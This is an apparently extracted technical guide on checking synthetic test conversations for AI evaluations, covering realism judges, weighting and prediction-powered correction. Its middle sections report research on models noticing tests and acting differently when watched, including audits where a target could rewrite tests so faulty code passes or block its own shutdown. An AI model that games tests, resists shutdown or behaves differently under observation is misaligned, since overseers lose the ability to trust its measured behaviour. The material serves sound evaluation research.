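The ratio matters because a raw score can be close to 0 and still be many times its expected value. In one simulation, Snoke and colleagues compared 5,000 real records with 5,000 synthetic ones, each with ten variables. A synthesiser that ignored correlations of 0.1 between the variables scored 0.014, which is 21 times the expected value. *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) treats an average score of 0.009 as evidence of high quality, but in the simulation that score would have been 13 times the expected value. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021), in *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*, suggest aiming for ratios below 10, and preferably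 below 3, rather than 1, because real data never follow a model exactly.

The formula also assumes that the synthesiser was fitted to the same real records that the classifier is given. If the team instead compares 300 generated conversations with 300 fresh ones from the logs, the two samples vary independently, and the expected score doubles to $(k-1)/(4N)$. With 30 yes-or-no labels per conversation, that is 0.0125. The design effect from variants of the same seed conversation raises it further, so the team should take only a few variants of each seed.

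Raab and colleagues found that the choice of classifier matters more than the choice of summary score. Snoke and colleagues synthesised a Scottish health survey of 8,721 people by drawing every attribute independently, which destroys the links between attributes. A logistic regression on single attributes gave the synthetic data a ratio of 1.3, hardly worse than the 1.2 it gave to two much better methods. When the regression included pairs of attributes, the ratio rose to 18.5. In a second example, from the 1901 census of Edinburgh, one method produced homes with a negative number of rooms. The logistic regression still gave it a better ratio than a rival method, 11 against 67. A decision tree, which can isolate every record below zero with a single split, ranked it last.

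Running the test on one attribute at a time helps locate faults. In Raab and colleagues' example, body weight had a ratio of 53 because the synthesiser had created too many missing values for it. No other attribute exceeded 3. Generating weight earlier in the sequence reduced its ratio to 0.3. People who know the subject may still notice errors that the classifier misses. For example, Raab and colleagues were once told that their synthetic pupils were being excluded from school at weekends.

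The test stops working when the seed has only 20 conversations. With 20 variants, the formula gives an expected score of $(k-1)/320$, or 0.094 with 30 attributes, but it assumes that the predicted probabilities stay close to one half, which is not true of such small samples. If each record is 30 numbers, such as coordinates from an embedding, a logistic regression can perfectly separate the two groups in more than 99% of the ways to split 40 records into equal halves. The score would then be 0.25 even if both groups came from the same logs. Testing the classifier on records left out of its training avoids this false alarm, but an accuracy of 50% measured on 40 records has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

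### A language model as the classifier

A language model can serve as the classifier without any training on the team's records, because it already has some idea of what tests and real conversations look like. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used one to measure the realism of transcripts produced by Petri's auditor model. Their judge sees one audit transcript and one real transcript, knows that exactly one is a test, and ranks them by realism. If $R_1,\dots,R_m$ are the real transcripts, the realism win rate of an audit transcript $t$ is

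$$W(t) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[\text{the judge ranks } t \text{ as more realistic than } R_j\big].$$

A judge that could not distinguish the two kinds would produce an average of 50%.

The main experiment concerned reward hacking, which here means changing a test so that faulty code passes it. In each of five scenarios, the auditor asked the target to fix a bug and leave the tests alone, but one test was impossible to pass. Kissane and colleagues ran ten audits per scenario and compared each with 25 of Kissane's own sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge. The auditor normally makes up the target's instructions, tools and code. Giving it a library of real ones raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

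In a second experiment, the target learned that a newer version would replace it and had a chance to block its shutdown. The comparison set was 30 real transcripts: ten coding sessions, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests, and ten in which the user was vulnerable or in an unusual situation.

| Audit | What the auditor had | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Standard instruction | 4.6% |
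| Reward hacking | Real instructions, tools and code added | 32.8% |
| Shutdown | Original seed instruction, real materials | Near 0% |
| Shutdown | Rewritten seed instruction | 15.0% |
| Shutdown | Rewritten seed instruction, real materials | 19.3% |

Real materials were not enough to make the shutdown story believable. Making the story more detailed and plausible helped more. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar result across several open-weight models, where suspicion depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surroundings were.

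The rates depend heavily on the judge and the comparison set. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed greatly in how well they spotted the same audits, although it made little difference which of the two was the target. The 25 coding sessions came from one person and involved lower stakes than a typical audit, so a judge could do well by picking the more dramatic transcript. Win rates from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same judge and the same real transcripts.

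Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many real chat messages from vulnerable users as inspiration for tests of sycophancy, but the messages it wrote were hardly more realistic. Showing a generator 20 real conversations may likewise do little to make the users it simulates sound real.

Greater realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. This is only weak evidence that realism doesn't matter, because with 50 audits in each condition, a rate near 50% would have had to change by about 20 percentage points to be significant. For the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, the rate rose slightly, with wide error bars. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, being tested.

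### When the target model notices the test

Unlike a travel model, which processes an implausible household like any other, a target model may recognise an implausible conversation as a test and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate.

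Suppose the target model suspects a test in a share $a_T$ of the test cases and a share $a_R$ of comparable real conversations. If it fails at rate $r_1$ when it suspects a test and $r_0$ when it doesn't, the measured failure rate differs from the real one by

$$(a_T - a_R)(r_1 - r_0).$$

With $a_T = 80\%$, $a_R = 10\%$, $r_1 = 1\%$ and $r_0 = 3\%$, the failure rate is 1.4% in the test and 2.8% in real use.

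The realism win rate limits the size of the first factor. If no model can tell the two kinds of conversation apart better than the judge does, then $a_T - a_R$ is at most $1 - 2W$, where $W$ is the average win rate. At a win rate of 4.6% the limit is 91 points, so the target's suspicions could differ almost completely between tests and real use. At 32.8% the limit is 34 points, and with the failure rates above the error would be at most 0.7 points. This is a strong assumption, because a target model that tells the conversations apart better than the judge could exceed the limit.

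#### How often models recognise tests, and how often they say so

Current models recognise tests well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and roughly corresponds to one minus the realism win rate. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activations of 15 open-weight models and found that the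 distinction between tests and real use became clearer, at a predictable rate, as models grew.

Models mention their suspicions much less often. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) collected 3,000 answers to honesty-test questions from each of six open-weight models. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Yet a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations could separate tests from real use in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for such remarks in models' written reasoning and found a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

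Rates are higher for some of the leading companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, against 1–3% for earlier models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always voiced. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more often than earlier models. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) says that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for behaviour such as deception.

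#### How much their behaviour changes

The clearest evidence comes from changing a model's internal activations to make it more or less suspicious that it is being tested, then measuring how its behaviour changes. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with harmful tasks. Reducing suspicion in Qwen3 raised the share of tasks it carried out from 20% to 42%. In QwQ, reducing suspicion lowered the share from 36% to 29%, and increasing suspicion raised it to 56%. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may assume that nobody will get hurt. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

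Compliance also varies with the kind of test a model describes in its reasoning. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. A single rate of evaluation awareness would count both kinds of response together.

Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This fits the idea that suspicion had made it behave better. But a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content may also be easier to mislead in real use, so the experiment probably doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test.

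Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are optional annotations in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the result shows that models can adjust their behaviour without mentioning a test, but not how often they do. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the target model took the cases for real just because the transcripts contain no remarks about testing.

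### Petri's realism measures

Anthropic tried two ways of making Petri's audits less recognisable. One is a realism classifier, a prompted model that checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting. The other is revising the seed instructions by hand, mostly to add concrete background that the auditor would otherwise have to invent. Anthropic tested both on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. For Claude models, the median drop in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the revised instructions alone, and 47.3% with both.

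These are relative reductions. If a model had mentioned being tested in 40% of audits, a drop of 47.3% would leave 21%. Anthropic also tuned the changes to reduce spoken awareness, and had no concrete evidence of how much they reduced unspoken awareness. Later work in the Transformer Circuits Thread used a method that describes a model's internal activity in words, and detected less unspoken awareness after researchers rewrote inputs to be more realistic. This is somewhat encouraging, but nobody can check such descriptions against what the model really believed.

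For most target models, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but not necessarily because they were more careful. The revisions had made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models never noticed them. If a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it notices an opportunity, and it notices 100 opportunities in the original set but 60 in the revised one, its failures fall from ten to six with no change in its character. The team should therefore have the judge record whether the target model noticed the opportunity, and report the failure rate both for all cases and for the cases where it did.

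### Realistic cases and rare ones

Anthropic distinguishes between cases where a model suspects a test because the surroundings seem artificial and cases where the task itself makes it suspicious. Evaluators can make the surroundings more realistic without changing what they test, or replay real conversations so that they don't have to invent most of the surroundings. The task is harder to change because, for example, a test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give the model authority it could abuse.

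Real conversations can also raise the second kind of suspicion. Kissane and colleagues had their judge compare pairs of real transcripts from the mixed set, so every choice of a "test" was wrong. Sonnet 4.5 consistently judged the harmful WildChat conversations least realistic and the coding sessions most realistic, with the conversations involving vulnerable users in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests from WildChat, each wrote in about 1% of cases that it might be facing a test.

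A realism filter will therefore tend to remove the harmful and unusual cases that a safety test is meant to cover, much as a quality filter removes messy ones. Suppose the team has 900 ordinary candidates and 100 with harmful requests, and the filter keeps 80% of the ordinary ones and 20% of the harmful ones. If the target model fails 0.1% of ordinary cases and 5% of harmful ones, filtering reduces the expected number of failures from about six to under two.

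Weighting can restore the harmful cases to their original share, but only 20 of them are left, and those are the ones the judge rated most realistic. If the target model fails mainly on the stranger cases that were removed, the weighted failure rate will still be too low. It is safer to rewrite a case that gets a low realism score, and to delete it only if a person agrees that no user would write it.

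### Comparing like with like

The judge's bias against harmful conversations matters less if the team compares each test case only with real conversations of the same kind (the same stratum, in statistical terms). Suppose harmful test cases win 20% of the time against a mixed set of real conversations, and real harmful conversations win 25% of the time against the same set. The test cases are then almost as convincing as real ones, even though their win rate is far below 50%. When the team compares harmful test cases directly with real harmful conversations, 50% is again the right standard.

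Matching is also appropriate because the error that suspicion causes in a failure rate depends on $a_T - a_R$, so a target model that is suspicious of harmful requests in general does not bias the result. If it suspects a test in 60% of harmful test cases and 50% of real harmful conversations, only the difference of ten percentage points matters. The team can add up the errors across strata, weighting each by its share of real use.

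Li and colleagues used strata to correct a related problem. The company whose model had written the assistant's replies affected how test-like a real conversation looked, and accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 had an average score of 0.41 on a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (test), while those with Gemini models had 0.60. Li and colleagues therefore grouped real transcripts by model family and by whether they were chats or agent sessions. If $s$ is a transcript's score, $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation in its group, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those for real transcripts from the judge's own family, the corrected score is

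$$s' = 0.9\,s + 0.1\left(\mu_0 + \sigma_0\,\frac{s-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}\right).$$

For all six models they checked, the correction brought the AUROC closer to the value it has when all the real transcripts come from the judge's own family. They gave the correction a weight of only 10% because some groups were too small to have reliable means and standard deviations.

Small strata would be a bigger problem for the team, because the conversations it most needs to match are the rarest in its logs. With ten real conversations in a stratum, as in Kissane and colleagues' mixed set, a test case that fools the judge five times could have a true win rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Averaging over many test cases reduces some of this noise, but if the ten real conversations are unusually mild, every test case will look too extreme beside them. Broader strata contain more real conversations, but those conversations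 match the test cases less closely. A single category for harmful requests might pair a question about picking a lock with one about making a nerve agent, and the judge could then tell the test case from the real conversation by severity alone.

Some strata contain no real conversations. A company may have no record of an assistant that could block its own replacement, so it has nothing to compare with a shutdown scenario. The team can still use real instructions, tools and code, and ask people who run such systems whether the events could happen. It can also run a harmless version of the scenario in the same surroundings and compare that with ordinary sessions. Kissane and colleagues did something similar when they tested three routine programming tasks to check that real materials made the surroundings more convincing.

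## Correcting a synthetic set with real data

Suppose the team finds that its synthetic set contains too many distressed users and that the target model fails more often on generated conversations than on real ones. The team can correct the proportions by weighting the set to known totals. It can use a small random sample of real conversations to estimate the generator's error in the failure rate and subtract it. It can also generate several sets to see how much the failure rate depends on the generator.

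### Weighting generated cases

The team can rake its 1,000 generated cases to the company's totals the same way it would rake a seed, which gives each case a weight $w_i$. If $y_i$ is 1 when the target model fails case $i$ and 0 otherwise, the weighted failure rate is $\sum_i w_i y_i / \sum_i w_i$.

Uneven weights cost precision, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the average. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss by an effective sample size:

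$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If a set has 90 cases of one kind and 10 of another, reweighting it so that each kind counts for half gives each case of the first kind a weight of 50/90 = 0.56 and each case of the second a weight of 50/10 = 5. Across all 100 cases, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 278, so the effective sample size is 100²/278, or about 36.

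Kish's formula assumes that the outcome varies equally in both groups, which is rarely true of failures. If the target model fails 20% of the small group and 1% of the large one, the 100 cases give about the same precision as 21 evenly split ones. If the rates are swapped, the equivalent rises to about 123. An evaluator who expects failures to cluster in one kind of conversation should therefore generate more of that kind from the start.

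Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, apply the formula to panels of synthetic consumers. As working defaults, they use a panel if its effective size is above 10% of its actual size, use it with caution between 1% and 10%, and abandon it below 1%. This ratio can mislead when every generated case is equally unlike real use, because the weights are then about equal and the ratio is close to 1. Tigre and Souto therefore also train a classifier to tell synthetic profiles from real ones, and abandon the panel if the classifier's AUROC exceeds 0.95.

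### What weights leave unrepaired

Weighting can't account for kinds of conversation that the generator never produced, because the synthetic set has no cases of them to weight. If these conversations make up 14% of real use and the weighted failure rate on the rest is 1%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere between 0.86% and 14.86%.

Weights also leave the content of each case as it is. Let $\pi_c$ and $q_c$ be the shares of cell $c$ in real use and in the test set, as before. Let $r_c$ be the target model's failure rate on real conversations in the cell and $s_c$ its rate on generated ones. The error of the raw failure rate is

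$$\sum_c q_c s_c - \sum_c \pi_c r_c = \sum_c (q_c - \pi_c)\,s_c + \sum_c \pi_c\,(s_c - r_c).$$

Correct weights remove the first sum but not the second. Suppose distressed users account for 10% of use and the generator makes all of them state their distress openly. If the target model fails in 1% of these synthetic cases but 4% of real ones, where the distress is harder to notice, distressed users will add 0.1 percentage points to the weighted estimate of failure prevalence instead of 0.4.

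Tigre and Souto use a similar decomposition, into "wrong who" and "wrong what". In one application, the language model Falcon-40B had answered as 2,286 real respondents to the 2016 American election survey, rating each party from 0 to 100. The profiles matched by design, so there was almost nothing to reweight, and about 97% of the error was "wrong what". The model rated the Democratic Party 18.7 points too low when answering as Democrats and 3.0 points too high when answering as Republicans. Weighting helped more when Tigre and Souto used the whole panel to estimate one group's answers, cutting the error from 33.1 to 21.6 points for young Democrats and from 28.8 to 14.5 for older Republicans.

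### Subtracting the generator's error

The team can estimate the second sum by running the target model on real and generated versions of the same conversations. Suppose the company has labelled 5,100 randomly chosen conversations by topic, mood, language and length, but privacy rules allow the team to replay the text of only 100, also chosen at random. The generator writes one conversation from each of the 5,100 sets of labels. The target model fails 30% of the 5,000 synthetic conversations without replayable real text. It fails 12% of the 100 real conversations and 25% of the synthetic versions of those 100. On this evidence, the generator overstates the failure rate by 13 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 30% − 13%, or 17%.

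Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out this correction for machine-learning predictions in general. With $N$ synthetic cases whose outcomes are $\tilde f_j$, and $n$ real conversations with outcomes $y_i$ and twins' outcomes $f_i$, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat p = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n}.$$

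The method assumes nothing about how good the predictions are, since bad ones only widen the interval. Survey statisticians have known it as the difference estimator since the 1970s. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows it in detail.

The 100 pairs might look like this:

| | Twin fails | Twin passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversation fails | 10 | 2 | 12 |
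| Real conversation passes | 15 | 73 | 88 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The differences $y_i - f_i$ then have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/5000 + 0.16/100}$, or 4.05 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 25%.

### When the real records do better alone

The 100 real conversations alone give an unbiased estimate of 12%, with an interval from about 6% to 18%. That interval is narrower than the corrected one, so using the 5,100 generated cases made the team's estimate less precise.

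According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the correction helps only if $\sigma_f^2/N + \sigma^2_{y-f}/n$ is less than $\sigma_y^2/n$. With 5,000 synthetic cases the first term hardly matters, so the correction helps roughly when the differences between real and synthetic outcomes vary less than the real outcomes do. Here the differences have a variance of 0.16 and the real outcomes have a variance of 0.106, so the correction does not help.

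The remedy is to trust the synthetic cases only in part. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies their contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde f} - \bar f), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)} .$$

A $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the synthetic cases, and a $\lambda$ of 1 applies the full correction. In the example, the best value is 0.37. The twins failed five percentage points less often than the other synthetic cases, which suggests that the 100 real conversations were slightly easier than usual. The estimate therefore rises from 12% by 0.37 × 5 points, to 13.8%. Its interval runs from about 8% to 19%, which is as narrow as the interval 132 real conversations would give.

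This overstates the gain a little, because the team has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same 100 pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the tuned correction beats the real records alone only if the correlation between real and synthetic outcomes is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.10 for 100 records and 0.24 for 20. If the team splits its records so that each weight is estimated from different records than the average it adjusts, the threshold for 20 rises to 0.35. The example's correlation of 0.50 would exceed these thresholds, but failures are not normally distributed. Among 20 random conversations the team would expect two or three failures, and the estimated correlation would depend almost entirely on those.

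Krsteski and colleagues had four small language models simulate answers to a US diet survey and two opinion questions. They compared prompting with demographic details, prompting with personas based on people's earlier answers, and two kinds of fine-tuning. Without correction, the four methods missed the true average by 35% to 86%. With a tuned correction based on 100 real people, they missed by 3% to 5%. But the weight on the simulated answers, $\lambda$, averaged only 0.15 for the diet survey and 0.3 and 0.05 for the two opinion questions, so the corrected figures were mostly the averages of the 100 people. The simulated answers improved precision by as much as surveying 14 more people would at best, and one to seven more on average. The full correction, with $\lambda$ at 1, was only about as precise as surveying 57 to 68 real people.

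Evaluators can easily credit a correction with an improvement that came from the real data. Tigre and Souto withdraw their earlier formula for this reason. It had seemed to remove over 90% of the error in several tests, but the term meant to correct the language model cancelled out exactly, and most of the result came from the average of the real answers. An evaluator should always report the estimate from the real records alone beside the corrected one.

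Results improve when the generator or predictor has more relevant information. In *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) predicted critics' wine ratings from the text of their reviews, and needed 48% to 54% fewer human ratings than a plain average to reach the same accuracy. Reviews are good predictors of ratings, whereas age and income reveal little about what somebody ate yesterday. Four labels are probably also weak predictors of whether an assistant will fail. The team could raise the correlation by labelling the details that make its assistant misbehave, such as whether the user has made a mistaken claim.

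### Which real records can correct the set

Both the 100 real conversations and the 5,000 lists of labels have to be random samples of the target population. The team's original 20 bad conversations don't qualify, because the gap between real and generated versions of bad conversations may be very different from the gap in ordinary use.

The twins also have to be made with the same prompt, generator and filters as the other synthetic cases. If the team gave the generator the full text of the 100 real conversations to write their twins, the twins would resemble the originals too closely. The target model might then fail 13% of the twins instead of 25%. The apparent error would shrink to one point, and the team would report 29%.

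For the same reason, the records used to correct the set must not have been used to build it. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this mistake double-dipping. When they used the same house prices to train a model and to correct it, the errors looked too small and the intervals were too narrow. Tigre and Souto cite the result as a fall in coverage from 90% to 47%, so more than half of the intervals missed the true value. A team that tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose twins best match the 100 real conversations makes a milder version of the same mistake.

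Even a random draw from the logs can be selective, because some users don't allow anyone to read their conversations. If the company has labels for all $M$ conversations and knows which texts are available, it can correct for differences in availability:

$$\hat p = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\hat\mu_i + \frac{R_i}{\hat a_i}\,(y_i - \hat\mu_i)\right].$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the failure rate predicted from the labels and the twin's outcome, $R_i$ is 1 if the real text is available, and $\hat a_i$ is the estimated probability that it is available. If distressed users give permission half as often as others, each difference observed for them gets twice the weight.

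This works only if, among conversations with the same labels, whether the user gives permission is unrelated to whether the assistant fails. Tigre and Souto tested the estimator by hiding some of the real answers in the election survey. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded attributes, the average error was at most 0.03 points on the 100-point scale. When it depended on the answer itself, the error was more than five points, and at most 0.4% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. If users withhold permission after embarrassing conversations, and those are the ones where the assistant fails, the team can't correct the estimate using the conversations it is allowed to read.

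### One correction for several groups

A correction that is accurate on average can still leave errors in every group. Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to a fine-tuned model's answers about diet, then measured the error in seven groups. It fell in six, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%).

Comparisons between groups are especially vulnerable to errors that a shared correction can't remove. Mozer considers an experiment with machine-scored essays, where the scoring error differs between the treated and untreated groups. If the researcher applies the same correction to both groups, it cancels when they subtract one group's average from the other's. The difference in scoring error therefore stays in the result, however many essays people mark by hand.

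Evaluators face this problem whenever they compare two target models. Suppose an old and a new model both fail 12% of real conversations. The old one fails 30% of the generated cases, and the new one, which is better at recognising tests, fails 18%. If the team corrects both rates by the same amount, it will report a 12-point improvement that doesn't exist in real conversations. It has to run both models on the real conversations and correct each separately, which takes computing time but no extra records. Separate corrections for distressed and calm users need more records, because each group must have enough of its own.

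### Combining several synthetic sets

The methods so far treat the generator as fixed. Statisticians who publish synthetic microdata have long allowed for the fact that another run of their model could have produced a different population. Following Rubin's 1993 proposal, they release several synthetic sets, and the user analyses each one and combines the results.

Let $q_l$ be the estimate from set $l$ and $v_l$ its ordinary sampling variance, for $m$ sets. The combined estimate is the average of the $q_l$. Let $W$ be the average of the $v_l$ and $B$ the variance of the $q_l$ between sets. For fully synthetic data, *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) gives Rubin's variance as

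$$T = \left(1 + \frac1m\right)B - W .$$

The minus sign removes sampling variation from $B$. The sets differ partly because each comes from a different plausible population and partly because each is a finite sample from its population. $B$ includes both kinds of variation, but only the first is uncertainty about the real population.

Suppose the team generates five sets of 1,000 cases, and the target model fails 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 6% of them. The average is 3.6%. In squared percentage points, $B$ is 2.3, $W$ is about 0.35 and $T$ is 2.4, which gives a standard error of 1.55 points. With only five sets, the multiplier for the interval is large (it comes from a $t$ distribution with about three degrees of freedom), so the interval runs from zero to about 8.5%. If the team had pooled all 5,000 cases as one sample, it would have reported an interval of 3.1% to 4.1%.

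The right rule depends on how the synthetic sets were made. Some agencies keep the original records and replace only the sensitive values. For such partially synthetic data, *Private Tabular Survey Data Products through Synthetic Microdata Generation* (2021) gives $T = B/m + W$. Using that rule on the team's five sets would wrongly shrink the standard error from 1.55 points to 0.9. The analyst must also decide whether to estimate a value for the population or the value the original data would have shown. *On integrating the number of synthetic data sets m* (2022) points out that only the population estimate's uncertainty must include the sampling error of the original data.

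Rubin's rule assumes that each set reflects a fresh draw of everything the statistician is unsure about. Running the same prompt five times with the same 20 seed conversations violates this assumption, because the sets would differ only by chance. On average, $B$ would then be about equal to $W$, and $T$ would be about $W/5$, as if the team had 5,000 independent cases. $T$ would be negative in about half of such experiments. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) uses Reiter's replacement formula for negative values, but for the team a negative value would mainly be a sign that nothing important had varied between the sets.

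*Fully Synthetic Data for Complex Surveys* (2023) describes a procedure that the team could adapt. The procedure builds several pseudo-populations by resampling the original survey, takes a random sample from each, fits a new model to each sample and generates data from that model. For each synthetic set, the team could draw 20 conversations with replacement from its seed and give them to a generator, varying the prompt wording and the choice of generator between sets. The spread between sets would show how much the failure rate depends on those choices. It would not reveal a fault that all the generators share or a bias in how the team picked the seed.

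### Why more synthetic cases stop helping

In the example of 5,000 synthetic cases and 100 real ones, generating infinitely many synthetic cases would reduce the margin of error only from 7.9 to 7.8 points. The remaining error comes from the 100 pairs.

The same holds for any synthetic set. A generated conversation depends on the seed, the totals, the model and some random numbers, and the random numbers say nothing about users. Whatever the set can reveal about real use was therefore already in the other three. The model may contribute a great deal, but generating more cases only shows its assumptions more exactly. (Running the target model on more cases does provide new information about the target model, namely how it behaves on conversations like these.)

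Suppose the team had instead made the 5,000 cases by generating 50 variants of each of the 100 real conversations. If it used all 50 variants as twins, the calculation would add and subtract the same synthetic failure rate, leaving the 12% found in the real conversations. The original design gained precision only because the 5,000 lists of labels described 5,000 further real conversations.

Treating synthetic cases as new information leads to narrow intervals around the wrong value. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example where 40% of real people would say yes to a question but 60% of simulated ones do. The interval from half a dozen simulated answers is too wide to be useful, but with about 18 or more it is narrow enough to exclude the true figure of 40%.

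Huang and colleagues propose using past questions whose real answers are known to choose how many simulated answers to use. For each number $k$, they build an interval from $k$ simulated answers to each past question, widen it by a fixed factor, and count how often the intervals miss the real average. They choose the largest $k$ for which the intervals at $k$ and every smaller number miss rarely enough. This $k$ is roughly the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as the model's. An AI company could do the same with behaviours whose real rates it has already measured. If $k$ were 40, and the team generated 1,000 cases about a new behaviour, it should report an interval as wide as 40 cases would give. This requires no real data on the new behaviour, but it assumes that the generator is about as accurate there as on the old ones.

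### Dividing scarce real records

The team can use a real conversation as a seed in the generator's prompt, to help correct the failure rate, or as held-out data for checking coverage and realism. Using it for more than one of these purposes risks double-dipping. Random conversations are scarce. The team's 20 bad conversations can't be used for correction, but they make good seeds, provided the same seeds go into the prompts for the twins and for the other cases.

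Correction should usually get most of them. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 real answers between fine-tuning and correction, and the error was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning. Giving fine-tuning 80% produced the largest average gain in precision, but that gain was very uncertain and the error was higher. In the wine study, with 10,000 ratings, the best share for fine-tuning was about 10%. Ye and colleagues derive it from how quickly the predictions improve. If $s$ of $n$ records go to fine-tuning and the variance of the remaining prediction errors falls as $as^{-\alpha}+b$, the best $s$ minimises

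$$\frac{as^{-\alpha}+b}{n-s}.$$

The numerator falls as the predictions improve, and the denominator falls as fewer records remain for correction. Only the variance of the errors matters, so a model that rated every wine three points too low would be harmless after correction. With very few records, prompting followed by correction did better than fine-tuning.

A similar calculation limits how many random records the team can afford to use for anything other than correction. With a tuned weight, the synthetic cases remove a share $\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and synthetic outcomes. Using $s$ of $n$ records as seeds or for checks therefore leaves the estimate more precise than a plain average of all $n$ only if

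$$\rho^2 > \frac{s}{n}.$$

At the example's correlation of 0.5, the limit is a quarter of the real conversations. With 300 random conversations, the team could set aside 60 to check coverage and choose between prompts, and use the other 240 for the correction. Its margin of error would be about 3.6 points, compared with 3.7 from averaging all 300. The synthetic cases would roughly make up for the precision lost by setting aside the 60, and add almost none beyond that. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 4%, or 12 conversations. The team should then estimate the failure rate from the real conversations alone and use the synthetic set only to find new failures.

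The team could also use every conversation for both seeding and correction. It would divide its random conversations into five groups, seed the generator with four, correct with the fifth, and rotate, so that no conversation corrects synthetic cases it helped seed. This adds little work with prompting because nobody has to retrain a model five times, though each rotation needs its own synthetic set.

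The remaining choice is how to divide the real records used for correction among kinds of conversation. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, studied the equivalent choice for survey questions. The best weight on the language model's answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another. With real answers spread evenly over the questions, the tuned correction lowered the mean squared error by only 3.6% and 1.5%, respectively. Allocating more of the real answers to the questions where the model was least reliable brought the total reduction to 11.4% and 10.5%.

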